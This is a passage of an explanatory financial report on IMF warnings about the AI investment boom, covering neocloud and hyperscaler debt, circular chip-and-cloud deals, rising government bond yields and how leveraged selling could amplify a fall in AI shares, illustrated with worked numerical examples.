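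For example, a hyperscaler that earns 100 before interest and owes 5 in interest could lose half its earnings and still pay easily. A neocloud that earns 10 and owes 8 in interest could not pay in full after a 30% fall in earnings, because it would have only 7 left.

AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay for computing power years ahead, partly from revenue they have yet to earn. A neocloud can borrow against a laboratory's promise and use the money to buy chips. The lender then depends on the laboratory's payments, though it may never have lent to the laboratory itself. If the laboratory grows more slowly than planned and cuts its payments, the neocloud may default even though its data centre works.

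It is less clear whether one such failure would matter beyond the AI industry. In April IMF staff examined 73 companies involved in AI and found that hyperscalers and chip developers had paid for their investments without seriously weakening their finances. Operators and power suppliers looked more vulnerable to the cost of rapid expansion, but the staff considered them less important to the financial system. The failure of a small neocloud could still cause wider trouble if its lenders had backed many similar companies, or if it made lenders doubt the others.

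### Long-dated debt for short-lived chips

In Sintra in June, Adrian said that hyperscalers' borrowing worried him more than their share prices. In *AI最大风险不是泡沫，而是“借钱狂奔”！IMF发出警告*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李 wrote that the companies were using medium- and long-term debt to pay for equipment that may soon be out of date. The bonds may run for ten years or more. Adrian thought the approach could work as long as AI kept earning money. If profits fell short, companies might struggle to pay their debts.

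Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips with a useful life of five years and pays for them with a ten-year bond at 5% interest, with the $10 billion due at the end. After five years it has paid $2.5 billion in interest and still owes $10 billion, but the chips are worth little. If it borrows another $10 billion to replace them, it owes $20 billion and has one working set of chips.

The company can avoid this by setting aside $2 billion a year for repayment. With $500 million of interest, the chips then have to bring in $2.5 billion a year after electricity and other running costs. If they bring in only $1.5 billion, the company can save just $1 billion a year. When the chips wear out, it has $5 billion in savings against a $10 billion debt, and nothing left to rent out.

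Banks usually have the opposite mismatch. They borrow from depositors who can withdraw at any time and lend the money for years, so they can fail in days if depositors panic. Holders of a ten-year bond cannot normally demand early repayment, so a hyperscaler that issues one has years to find new customers or cut costs. A long bond is safer in this respect than a three-year loan that the company would have to renew during a downturn. The mismatch Adrian describes is therefore more likely to weaken companies slowly than to cause a sudden rush for cash.

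In April, IMF staff estimated the effect of shorter equipment lives on hyperscalers' profits. Judging by their accounts, ten hyperscalers expected their equipment to last about seven years on average. Their property and equipment equaled 46% of their yearly revenue. Spreading that cost over three years instead of seven would raise the yearly expense from about 6.6% of revenue to about 15.3%. That increase of nearly nine percentage points is close to the drop of just over nine points in profit margins that the staff calculated.

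If the hyperscalers borrowed everything they needed to replace equipment after three years, their debt would rise from about $800 billion to more than $1 trillion. But that scenario is severe because it applies the shorter life to buildings and power equipment as well as chips. The staff described obsolescence as mainly a business risk for the hyperscalers, not an imminent threat to financial stability.

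### How strong is the case for the borrowers?

The April GFSR gives a good counterargument to Adrian's concern. Hyperscalers had robust balance sheets and large cash flows, investors were eager to buy their bonds, and IMF staff judged that risks to financial stability remained contained. In the January BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) also considered the risks moderate, but warned that the boom could last only if AI firms met high earnings expectations. Free cash flow has fallen since then, which weakens this argument but doesn't overturn it, because a company can have less spare cash each year and still be far from default.

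Chips may also earn money for longer than the pessimists expect, because a chip that is too slow to train the newest model can still run older or smaller ones. Suppose a chip costs $0.50 an hour to run and its rental price falls from $2 to $1. Its owner still makes $0.50 an hour by keeping it on, but that is only a third of what was previously left for lenders. A chip can therefore be worth running and still not earn enough to repay the loan used to buy it.

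The evidence for both long and short chip lifetimes is weak. The seven-year average comes from accounting choices and covers buildings as well as chips. IMF staff wrote that advanced chips could become obsolete within two years, but that figure is not a measurement of how long chips have stayed in use.

Electricity shortages could shorten a chip's working life. New data centres can wait two to seven years for a power connection, so an owner with limited power may replace working chips with new ones that do more with the same electricity. If chips are scarce instead, customers will keep renting the old ones. Chip makers' resale guarantees suggest that some lenders do not want to rely on the second-hand market.

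Credit spreads show how worried bond investors are. A spread is the extra yield they demand for lending to a company instead of to a government they consider safe. Spreads on US investment-grade bonds had changed little by November 2026 and were still below their long-run median, according to the Fed. Spreads on bonds from riskier companies had risen slightly.

But Christine Lagarde, the president of the ECB, told members of the European Parliament in November that heavy borrowing had raised hyperscalers' own borrowing costs in both dollars and euros, with only small and temporary effects on similar companies (Lagarde 2026). The rise may partly reflect the large number of bonds that investors have to absorb, so it does not necessarily mean that they expect defaults.

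Credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower failing to pay, measure that fear more directly. In April, insuring $10 million of a hyperscaler's debt cost between $20,000 and $160,000 a year, depending on the company. If lenders could recover 40% of their money after a default, the highest price would imply a yearly default risk of at most about 2.7%, and the lowest about 0.3%. IMF staff estimated that the average price would rise by around $60,000 if equipment lasted only three years and hyperscalers borrowed to replace it.

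These prices are weak evidence about neoclouds and the separate companies that own data centres, and those firms may do more of the borrowing in future. Lagarde expects AI-related bond issuance to grow substantially in the coming years as a wider range of companies joins the hyperscalers in the market.

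## What are circular AI deals, and why do they worry the IMF?

AI companies also raise money from the businesses that sell them chips and computing power. These deals are circular because the AI company promises to buy from the supplier, so part of the money comes back as sales. *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) gives a typical case, in which hyperscalers invest in AI laboratories and the laboratories buy data-centre capacity from the same hyperscalers.

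### How the money goes round

Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced one such deal in November 2025. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which runs on Nvidia chips.

Nvidia and Microsoft pay Anthropic for stakes in the company. Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft spends some of that money on Nvidia chips. Part of Nvidia's investment therefore returns to Nvidia as revenue. But Nvidia and Microsoft offered to invest at most $15 billion, half of what Anthropic promised to spend. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or from other investors.

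Such a deal can cost a chip maker less than it appears to. Suppose a chip maker invests 100 in a laboratory, which spends it all on chips that cost 40 to make. The chip maker reports revenue of 100 and a profit of 60. Because the 100 came back, it has spent only 40 in cash for its stake in the laboratory. That stake is cheap if the laboratory thrives, but if it fails, the chip maker has in effect given the chips away and must write off a stake it had valued at 100.

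Other investors learn less than usual from those sales, because in the chip maker's accounts the 100 looks the same as revenue from a customer who paid out of its own earnings. The price of the stake is also harder to interpret. A supplier may pay more than an ordinary investor would, because it expects to profit from the laboratory's orders as well as from the stake.

### What the IMF counted

IMF staff reviewed 14 publicly disclosed deals made since 2023. Investors led by hyperscalers put about $300 billion of equity (money for ownership stakes) into financially weaker AI firms, alongside $650 billion of debt, Stan reports. In return, they secured $1.4 trillion in future revenue from orders for chips or services.

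The equity and debt add up to $950 billion, or 68% of the promised purchases. Even if the AI firms could spend all of it on those purchases, they would still need another $450 billion, plus money to repay the debt.

The review covers only deals that companies disclosed, and it may also leave out deals that don't match the pattern the IMF staff described. In October 2025, for example, the chip maker AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs AMD chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. AMD is helping a customer pay for its chips, but it does so by giving away its own shares instead of investing in OpenAI.

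The totals could also include some money twice. If a laboratory promises to spend $30 billion with a cloud company, and the cloud company orders $15 billion of chips to serve it, the two orders add up to $45 billion. But the laboratory is spending only $30 billion, part of which pays for the chips. Similarly, if a hyperscaler borrows $10 billion to buy a stake in a laboratory, the totals could include $10 billion of debt and $10 billion of equity, although the laboratory received only $10 billion.

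Companies sometimes invest less than they announce. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. They did not complete that plan, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead. Counting the full $100 billion would have overstated Nvidia's investment by $70 billion.

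The firms that received the funding owe about $320 billion of the $650 billion in debt. Companies that borrowed to invest in those firms or to build data centres for them presumably owe the other $330 billion or so.

According to Stan, a handful of AI firms hold most of the financing and have made most of the promises to buy. That makes the 14 deals riskier than 14 independent deals would be. If each deal were the same size, involved a different firm and had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of at least half failing would be less than 1 in 5,000. If a single firm were behind half of the deals and had a 10% chance of failing, that chance would be at least 1 in 10.

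### Wrong-way risk and the "triple whammy"

A lender usually wants security that holds its value when the borrower gets into trouble. A bank that lends to a bakery and takes gold as security can sell the gold if the bakery fails, but shares in the bakery would lose their value in the same failure. This is called wrong-way risk, where an exposure loses value just as the other party becomes less able to pay.

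The October GFSR applied the term to suppliers and other investors in circular deals. Their stakes and loans "depreciate in value precisely when future revenue streams tied to them are impaired", according to the passage Stan quotes. If a supplier's sales fall because a customer it partly owns is in trouble, its stake in that customer also loses value and can't make up for the lost sales.

Jason Wu, an assistant director at the IMF, called this a "triple whammy" at a press briefing, Stan reports, citing CNBC. He probably meant the three losses that Vamvakidis and Wu describe in their blog post: if an important AI firm with such funding gets into trouble, its suppliers have to lower their revenue forecasts, investors' stakes in the firm lose value, and the debt built up in the deals is worth less.

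The trouble could start even if overall demand for AI doesn't fall. Georgieva mentions disappointing revenue at AI developers and "unsettling incidents" involving the most advanced models, which could damage confidence. A serious accident with one developer's model might drive away its customers while its rivals kept growing.

Circular deals can also expose "core" AI firms to failures elsewhere in the industry. The October GFSR separates these firms from the rest, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. The outlet assumes that the core includes profitable chip makers such as Nvidia and TSMC, and notes that, in theory, the failure of a company outside it would hurt only that company's investors. But in a circular deal, those investors may include a core firm that was also counting on the failed company's orders.

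### What a shortfall would cost

In a hypothetical deal one hundredth the size of the IMF's totals, a supplier buys a $3 billion stake in a laboratory, lenders provide $6.5 billion, and the laboratory promises to buy $14 billion of computing power from the supplier. For simplicity, this example assumes that the laboratory owes all of the debt and pays no interest.

The laboratory needs $20.5 billion to pay for the computing and repay its lenders. It has raised $9.5 billion, so it needs another $11 billion from customers, plus enough to cover staff and other running costs.

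Suppose customers provide only $5 billion, leaving the laboratory with $14.5 billion. If the laboratory notices the problem early, it can buy $8 billion of computing instead of $14 billion and still repay its lenders in full. The supplier then loses $6 billion of sales and, if 60% of each sale would have been profit, $3.6 billion of profit. It could also lose its $3 billion stake if the laboratory has little value left.

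The lenders do worse if the laboratory keeps buying computing, hoping that customers will come. If it has spent $10 billion on computing by the time it fails, only $4.5 billion remains for the lenders, who lose $2 billion. The supplier loses its $3 billion stake and $4 billion of sales, which would have brought it $2.4 billion of profit.

In this second case, the supplier's loss depends on who made the loans. It loses $5.4 billion if outside lenders made them, and $7.4 billion if it made or guaranteed them itself. If it had sold the same computing power without funding the customer, it would have lost only the $2.4 billion of profit.

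In the deals that IMF staff reviewed, the firms receiving the money owed only about half of the debt. Scaled down to one hundredth of the size, the laboratory would owe $3.2 billion, and a data-centre company might owe the other $3.3 billion, borrowed to build capacity for the laboratory. If the laboratory cuts its purchases early, it can repay its own lenders more easily, but the data-centre company loses the income it needs to repay its lenders.

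### Is the total $1.4 trillion or $1 trillion?

In a CNBC interview in November, Georgieva discussed an IMF estimate that looks smaller. It put circular financing among AI companies at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026).

The $1.4 trillion is what AI firms promised to spend, while the $1 trillion figure from November appears to be the funding behind those promises, so the lower number does not mean that circular deals had shrunk since October. In the October review, that funding was $950 billion, and debt made up 68% of it, which fits Georgieva's two-thirds. The slightly higher total in November could come from new deals or from rounding. Adding the $1 trillion to the $1.4 trillion would count some money twice, because the funding pays for some of the purchases.

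Another estimate is similar to the IMF's but probably measures something else, so the similarity is weak evidence that either is right. *IMF估算AI循环融资规模约1万亿美元 三分之二靠债务支撑* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体, cites unnamed market trackers that put circular purchase commitments and equity loops at $800 billion to $900 billion, and describes this as similar to the IMF's figure. The trackers' total includes promised purchases, which alone came to $1.4 trillion in the IMF's review, and does not appear to include debt.

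Georgieva said the amount was still relatively small but had grown quickly. For comparison, $1 trillion is about what the five largest hyperscalers would invest in 16 months at their 2026 rate.

In April, the IMF warned that a long war in the Middle East could slow AI investment and reduce the value of firms that increasingly relied on circular financing. At the time, its staff judged the effect on financial stability to be modest.

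### The case for supplier finance

Companies have long financed their customers' purchases. General Motors set up a finance business in 1919 to lend to car dealers and buyers, and makers of aircraft and farm machinery also offer loans. A supplier often knows its product and customers better than a bank does, and it may know how to resell the goods if a customer stops paying.

In the example where the laboratory cut its purchases early, the supplier had $6 billion of computing power left to sell. If other customers bought it at half price, the supplier would recover $3 billion of the lost sales. A rival that had won the laboratory's customers might need the capacity and pay full price. As with loans secured on chips, resale helps least when demand falls across the whole industry.

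Car loans are safer than circular AI deals, partly because the borrowers are less likely to run into trouble at the same time. General Motors had a very large number of borrowers, most of whom earned their wages outside the company, so if one lost a job, the others could still pay. The companies in the IMF's review depend on a handful of AI firms, all of which need spending on AI to keep rising.

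Defenders of the deals can also point to real demand for computing. According to Tom's Hardware, the core companies have already sold most of their production for years ahead. But some of those orders may come from circular deals, so they aren't proof that AI firms will be able to pay. Revenue from people and businesses that use AI is better evidence. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, a large sum for a product only three years old.

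The promised purchases are much larger, at $1.4 trillion. Even spread over ten years, that is $140 billion a year, seven times OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. Several firms share these commitments and their sales are growing fast, so they may be able to pay, but they will need much more revenue than OpenAI had then.

### The telecoms precedent

Makers of telecoms equipment relied heavily on supplier finance in the late 1990s. Lucent, one of the largest, lent new telephone and internet companies money to buy its equipment. By September 2000 it had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, equal to nearly a quarter of its annual revenue of about $34 billion.

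One of those customers was Winstar, which provided wireless internet connections to offices. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend it more.

A US appeals court later upheld an order for Lucent to return about $188 million that Winstar had paid it shortly before the bankruptcy. The court accepted that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not yet need, which helped Lucent meet its sales targets. A supplier that depends on a customer's orders can therefore weaken the customer by pushing it to buy too much.

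Many other young telecoms companies failed around the same time, and those that survived cut their orders. Lucent's revenue fell from about $21 billion in 2001 to $12 billion in 2002. Its shares, which had peaked above $80, fell below $1.

Nvidia's support for its customers may be about as large relative to its sales as Lucent's was. Tim Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, estimated that a pullback in Nvidia's financing could remove $50 billion or more from the system, EconoTimes reports. $50 billion is 23% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, though customers might not have spent all of it on Nvidia chips. The comparison with Lucent is rough because Arcuri estimated how much money would disappear, while Lucent's $8 billion was the total it had promised.

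But Nvidia could bear a loss much more easily than Lucent could, since $50 billion is only about five months of Nvidia's profit. Lucent had promised its customers more than it had earned in its best year.

The greater danger may be to lenders. Lucent made many of the loans itself, but in the deals the IMF reviewed, debt was more than twice as large as equity, and some of it probably came from lenders that do not sell chips or computing power. These lenders earn interest if AI succeeds, but they do not share in the extra sales that make the deals attractive to suppliers.

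Strong long-term demand would not necessarily save them. Internet traffic kept growing after the telecoms crash, but Winstar did not survive long enough to benefit. In December 2001 another telecoms company, IDT, bought Winstar's main assets for about $42 million, roughly 2% of the credit Lucent had once offered Winstar.

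## Why do rising government bond yields matter for AI shares?

Anyone who lends to an AI company or buys its shares could lend to a government instead. When the US Treasury pays 5%, a data-centre company has to offer lenders more than 5%, and buyers of its shares expect an even higher return.

Yields rose sharply in 2026. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, known as Treasuries, passed 5% in mid-September (Euronews, *US 10-year Treasury yield breaches 5% as global bond sell-off deepens*, 2026). On 1 October it reached its highest level since 2002 (The Irish Times, *Global bond sell-off pushes 10-year Treasury yield to highest since 2002*, 2026). Japan's ten-year yield had hit 3% a month earlier for the first time since 1996 (Reuters, *Global bond rout deepens as Japan yield hits key milestone*, 2026). German borrowing costs were also at a multi-decade peak by October (Reuters, *Why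 are world bond markets selling off again?*, 2026).

The Group of Seven includes those three countries as well as Britain, France and Italy. Its average ten-year yield rose by more than one percentage point between February and September, to the highest level in nearly two decades, according to *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes*, by two IMF officials (Dabla-Norris and Valdes, 2026).

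A ten-year government bond yield is the sum of the average short-term interest rate that investors expect over the ten years and the term premium, the extra return they want for tying up their money. If they expect short-term rates to average 4% and want a premium of 1%, the yield is 5%. Both parts have risen since the war in the Middle East began, according to Yicai's account of the October GFSR. Higher energy prices led investors to expect more inflation and higher central bank rates. Term premiums are now near the top of their historical range, especially in rich countries, mainly because investors worry about government deficits and the number of new bonds they will have to buy.

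Dabla-Norris and Valdes also attribute higher yields to strong demand for investment and hopes that AI will speed up growth. The AI boom is therefore one cause of the rise in yields that now threatens AI shares.

According to an AI-generated article on 金融界, Vamvakidis called the rise in yields clearly the biggest change in the risks since April, and a more immediate danger than an AI correction.

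### Why investors worry about public debt

IMF staff expect the world's public debt to exceed 100% of global GDP by 2030, a level it last reached just after the Second World War. They project that the average interest cost will rise from 2.3% in 2021 to 3.7% by 2031. A government whose debt equals its country's annual GDP would then spend another 1.4% of GDP on interest every year. US interest payments were about 2.8% of GDP before the pandemic, and Dabla-Norris and Valdes report a projection of 5.7% for 2031, roughly what the country will then spend on Social Security, its public pension system.

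Governments also face new costs, including defence, healthcare and pensions, according to Valdes, who heads the IMF's Fiscal Affairs Department, in Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026). Subsidies and tax cuts to hold down oil prices have cost governments another 0.5% of GDP on average. Excluding interest, governments will spend 3.3% of world GDP more than they collect in 2026. That gap would have to shrink to about 2.6% this year to stop debt from growing faster than the economy.

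Many rich countries have also shifted towards shorter-term debt, so higher rates reach their budgets sooner. Suppose a government owes 100 at 3% interest, and the market rate rises to 5%. If it has to replace 10% of the debt each year, its annual interest bill rises from 3 to 3.2 after the first year, compared with 3.6 if it has to replace 30%. It may then borrow more to pay the interest, which gives investors another reason to ask for a higher yield.

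Nobody knows how much debt would be too much. "Tipping points are unknown," Valdes said in Bangkok, according to Dow Jones' *IMF Urges Major Economies to Consolidate Budgets, Before Markets Force Them To* (2026).

### Higher yields and share prices

Vamvakidis and Wu warn that higher yields could lower the value of AI-related assets by raising the discount rate, the return investors require. In the formula price ÷ earnings = 1 ÷ (r − g), r is the discount rate and g is expected growth. If r rises from 8% to 8.5% while g stays at 5%, the price-to-earnings ratio falls from about 33 to 29 and the share price falls by about 14%. If g is 2%, the same rise in r lowers the price by only about 8%. AI shares are more exposed because more of their value depends on distant profits.

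If r had risen by a full percentage point, as the average G7 yield did, the price of the faster-growing share would have dropped by a quarter. The US market as a whole had no such fall in 2026, for at least two possible reasons. Some of the rise in yields came from hopes of faster growth, which also raise g and can cancel out the higher r. Investors may also have accepted a smaller reward for the risk of owning shares. When bonds yield 4% and investors require 8% from shares, that reward is 4 percentage points. If bond yields then rise to 5% and investors still require only 8% from shares, the reward shrinks to 3 points. The share price holds up, but it could fall later if investors again require 4.

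The reason for a rise in yields therefore matters as much as its size. Faster growth raises company profits as well as yields. Inflation may raise profits too, if companies can charge more, although it also raises their costs. Worry about public debt raises yields but not profits, so a further rise for that reason would be worst for AI shares.

### The cost of new AI debt

Spreads on US investment-grade bonds barely changed in 2026, so most of the rise in Treasury yields has probably been added to the interest hyperscalers pay on new bonds. By October, the Fed had counted $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing. One extra percentage point of interest on that debt would cost $6.8 billion a year, about 5% of Alphabet's 2025 profit alone, so the largest companies can afford it.

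Higher rates also add little to what a chip purchase has to earn, because chips have to pay for themselves quickly. If the equipment that the five largest hyperscalers buy in 2026 lasts five years, raising the required return from 10% to 11% adds only about $5 billion to the $199 billion a year the equipment has to bring in. Whether customers pay for AI services matters far more.

Rising yields threaten weaker borrowers more. A neocloud that earns 10 a year and owes 100 at 8% has 2 left after interest. If it has to refinance the whole debt at 9%, it has 1 left, and a 10% fall in earnings would leave it with nothing. Companies with long fixed-rate bonds avoid the higher rate until the bonds mature.

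### Bonds as collateral

Investors often borrow cash overnight or for a few weeks, using government bonds as collateral. This is called a repurchase agreement, or repo, because the borrower formally sells the bonds and promises to buy them back. Lenders will lend nearly the full value of the bonds because they regard them as safe.

Suppose an investor buys a ten-year bond for 100 with 2 of their own money and 98 from a repo lender. The bond pays 4 a year, so it yields 4%. If the market yield rises to 4.5%, the bond's price falls to about 96, and a lender who still wants a 2% margin will lend only about 94. The investor then has to repay the lender almost 4 in cash, nearly twice what they put in.

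Investors who need cash could sell bonds, which would push yields up a little more, or they could sell something else. Shares in the largest technology companies are among the easiest assets to sell quickly, so investors may sell them even if nothing has changed at those companies. Losses on bonds can also weaken banks just when governments have less money to help them, as IMF staff warned in April.

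### What could make the rise disorderly?

Share prices can adjust to a gradual rise in yields. IMF staff are more worried about a sudden rise, in which falling bond prices force investors to sell bonds.

Much of this concern is about the cash-futures basis trade. A hedge fund buys a Treasury with money borrowed from a repo lender while selling a futures contract, a promise to deliver such a bond later at a fixed price. The fund earns the small gap between the two prices. Suppose it buys a bond for 100, again with 2 of its own money, and locks in a profit of 0.10 over three months after paying for the loan. That profit is 0.1% of the bond's price but 5% of the fund's own money.

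Rising yields barely affect the fund, because it gains on the futures contract what it loses on the bond. But changes in the terms of its loan can still hurt it. If the repo rate rises by half a percentage point, borrowing 98 for three months costs an extra 0.12, and the trade loses money. If the lender doubles the safety margin from 2 to 4, a fund with no spare cash has to sell half of its bonds.

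In the first quarter of 2020, hedge funds sold an estimated $172 billion of Treasuries as they exited these trades. The sales contributed to a rapid rise in yields, and the Fed restarted open-ended Treasury purchases to calm the market. By April 2026, IMF staff put the basis trade at more than $1 trillion. Hedge funds' share of all Treasuries rose from about 4% in 2022 to 9% in 2025. This leaves the market "susceptible to a disorderly unwind", according to the GFSR, as quoted in *IMF warns bond yields face disorderly spike on debt and AI risks* (Randall, 2026). The ten largest hedge funds hold more than a third of the industry's total exposure, up from a fifth a decade ago, so trouble at one firm could move prices for all of them.

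Central banks used to absorb some of this kind of selling. After 2008 they bought large amounts of government bonds to hold yields down, but since 2022 several have let their holdings shrink. A central bank that wants lower yields buys bonds even when they are expensive, while most other buyers compare the yield with what they could earn elsewhere. Investment funds, foreign investors and households, which the IMF staff class as price-sensitive, now hold at least half of the government debt of the United States, Japan, Britain and the euro area.

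Bond auctions provide some evidence that buyers have become more demanding. On the most volatile tenth of auction days since 2023, the ten-year US yield has moved by at least 0.11 percentage points, compared with 0.06 in 2020–22. Yet bids for 30-year Treasuries have stayed at about 2.5 times the amount on sale. The IMF staff conclude that investors still want the bonds but require a higher yield to buy them. The comparison of yield movements is a little unfair because it does not adjust for the very low interest rates of 2020 and 2021.

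The October GFSR also contains good news. Hedge funds have closed some of their leveraged trades in US and euro-area bonds without obvious strain in the repo market, Yicai reports. Treasuries were easy to trade in the months before the report, and trading conditions had improved in Britain and the euro area. In Japan, however, yields have swung more widely and the gap between buying and selling prices has grown, especially for the longest bonds, since the central bank stopped capping long-term yields.

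Central banks can also buy bonds to contain a rise in yields, even when inflation is high. In September 2022, British government bond yields jumped after the government announced large unfunded tax cuts, and pension funds that had borrowed against those bonds had to sell them. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds in under three weeks, although it was raising interest rates at the time. That ended the forced selling, which suggests a disorderly rise in yields need not last long. But the Bank acted only after yields had jumped, and AI shares could start falling just as quickly.

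### When shares and bonds fall together

Many investors hold bonds partly to limit their losses when shares fall. Suppose a pension fund has $60 million in shares and $40 million in bonds, and its shares lose 20%, or $12 million. If its bonds gain 10%, or $4 million, its total loss is $8 million. If its bonds lose 10% instead, its total loss is $16 million.

Bonds protect investors best when the economy weakens because people spend less. Inflation then tends to fall, central banks cut interest rates, and existing bonds become more valuable. An oil shortage, by contrast, hurts company profits and raises inflation at the same time, so central banks may raise rates and both shares and bonds lose value.

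Shares and bonds both fell in 2022, when energy and food prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine. The S&P 500 lost about 18% including dividends, and a broad index of US bonds lost about 13%. In 2026 shares and long-term bonds again fell together in the United States, Japan, Britain and the euro area in the weeks after the war in the Middle East began. In April the IMF staff cited this as a sign that the bonds were losing their safe-haven properties, which they attributed to more frequent supply shocks since the pandemic. Bonds fell again on 14 September, the day chip shares fell by almost 6%.

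The danger to financial stability comes from investors who borrow more because they count on bonds to offset losses on shares. When both fall, these investors lose more than they planned for and may have to sell both. Those sales could turn a moderate fall in AI shares into a larger one.

### Would an AI slump raise or lower yields?

So far the trouble has started in the bond market. If it started with AI instead, yields might well fall. Companies would cut investment and borrow less, the economy would slow, and worried investors would move into safe assets such as government bonds. After the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, the Fed cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.25% in two years, and the ten-year Treasury yield fell from more than 6.5% in January 2000 to about 4% at the end of 2002.

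An AI slump would also cut tax revenue, because governments tax company profits, gains on shares and the pay of technology workers, which sometimes includes shares. US federal revenue fell by 12% between the 2000 and 2003 financial years, partly because Congress cut taxes, and a budget surplus of $236 billion became a deficit of $378 billion. Yields still fell, so in that case investors' demand for safe assets and lower interest rates outweighed the damage to the budget.

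That precedent is less reassuring than it looks because investors then held US federal debt worth about a third of GDP, and they now hold about 100%. Inflation was also low then, so the Fed was free to cut rates. In late September 2026, by contrast, investors saw a roughly 70% chance that the Fed would raise rates in October, according to The Irish Times' *Global bond sell-off spreads as oil holds above $100* (2026).

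Trading in early October gave mixed evidence on whether bonds still protect investors. Alarm about French government debt led some investors to buy Treasuries, but only briefly, according to MarketWatch's *As Treasury yields touch generational highs, investors brace for the market fallout* (2026). A weak US jobs report then came out, which would normally lower yields by making rate cuts more likely, but Duprey (2026) notes in *Global Bond Selloff Pushes U.S. Treasury Yields to 24-Year Highs* that yields rose. One day's trading proves little, but the rise fits the IMF's concern that bonds protect investors less well than they used to.

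On balance, the evidence suggests that yields would fall after an AI slump, at least at first. The fall would probably be smaller than after 2000 if energy prices were still pushing up inflation. Lost tax revenue could matter more later, especially in countries whose public finances investors already doubt.

### Does AI borrowing push up government yields?

AI companies and governments both sell long-term bonds, often to the same pension funds and insurers. If those investors have $100 to lend and governments want to borrow all of it, a hyperscaler that wants to borrow $10 has to offer a higher yield to attract some of that money. Governments may then have to offer higher yields too, unless people respond to the higher yields by saving more.

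AI borrowing is now large enough that it could plausibly be pushing up government bond yields. The $680 billion of new debt in 2026 equals more than a third of the US federal deficit of about $1.8 trillion for the 2025 financial year. Marc Seidner, an investment chief at the bond manager PIMCO, said AI companies were issuing enough long-term bonds to compete with governments for investors' money, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. He said this was not yet the main reason for higher yields. Randall reads the October GFSR the same way.

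The timing supports Seidner's caution. In 2026, bond investors reacted strongly to oil prices and to expectations about interest rates. Japan's yields rose sharply even though American companies do most of the AI borrowing. Public debt was also pushing up term premiums before AI companies borrowed on this scale.

AI bonds may have a larger effect through the repo market. When a company issues bonds, dealers often borrow in the repo market to hold some of them until they find buyers. Hedge funds use the same market to fund the basis trade. IMF staff found in April that US repo rates had become more sensitive to new bonds, especially those of investment-grade companies. A rush of AI bonds could therefore make the basis trade more expensive and lead hedge funds to sell Treasuries, even if AI companies still borrowed far less than governments.

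## How would a fall in AI shares spread, and how much damage could it do?

A fall in AI shares would first hurt investors who had bought them with borrowed money. According to an article on 金融界, the IMF's October GFSR finds that debt is growing among AI companies, hedge funds that invest in the industry, and individuals who borrow to buy AI shares. The more these groups owe, the more likely falling prices are to force investors to sell.

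### How much have investors borrowed?

Stan reports that hedge funds' gross equity positions and investors' margin loans together equal about 15% of advanced economies' GDP, and that the total has grown since 2024. That share of GDP is roughly $10 trillion. A margin loan is money a broker lends a customer to buy shares, with the shares as collateral.

Investors owe much less than $10 trillion, because a gross position also counts bets that prices will fall. Suppose a hedge fund with $100 million of its own money buys $150 million of chip makers' shares. It also borrows and sells $50 million of software shares, hoping to buy them back for less, so its gross position is $200 million. If all shares fall by 20%, it loses $30 million on the chip makers and gains $10 million on the software companies. Its net loss is $20 million, the same as if it had invested only its own $100 million in shares.

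A hedge fund that has bet on chip makers and against software companies loses money on both positions if chip makers fall and software shares rise. When many funds close these same positions at once, they cause those price moves themselves. IMF staff warn in the GFSR summary, reproduced in Slashdot's *IMF Warns of the Real AI Threat* (2026), that such crowded trades, together with hedge funds' borrowing, could worsen a market fall and harm prime brokers, the bank divisions that lend to hedge funds. Hedge funds managed about $13 trillion at the start of 2026, more than three times as much as in 2013, according to IMF figures in a commentary for Yicai.

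In March 2021, banks lost more than $10 billion on one such client, Archegos, a firm that invested one family's money. Archegos had used several banks to build up huge positions in a few companies, and no bank could see how much the others had lent. When the shares fell, it could not meet the banks' demands for cash. Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion. The wider stock market barely reacted, but Archegos's positions were not in the companies that dominate the market today.

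### Forced sales

The investor in the earlier example had twofold leverage, meaning they held shares worth twice their own money. After prices fell by 20%, they had to sell 40 of their 200 in shares.

With fourfold leverage, an investor with 100 of their own money would have shares worth 400 and a debt of 300. The same 20% fall leaves shares worth 320 and only 20 of the investor's own money. To return to fourfold leverage, the investor can keep just 80 of shares and has to sell 240. The general rule is:

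sale ÷ original value of the shares = fall in price × (leverage − 1)

The sale is therefore 20% of the original holding with twofold leverage and 60% with fourfold leverage.

These sales affect other investors by lowering the price. Suppose leveraged investors own 10% of all AI shares, and each 1% of the market that they sell lowers prices by another 2%. An initial fall of 20% then grows to about 25% if the investors have twofold leverage, and to about 34% if they have fourfold leverage. The selling fades because the investors have fewer shares to sell in each round. It ends sooner if people with spare cash decide the shares are cheap enough to buy.

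Borrowing can also start a fall. *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the IMF officials' warning that "growing leverage could be a catalyst for such a correction". A nervous lender, for example, might cut the maximum loan from 50% to 40% of the shares' value. The investor with 200 of shares and 100 of debt would then have to sell about 33 of shares, even though neither the share price nor the companies had changed.

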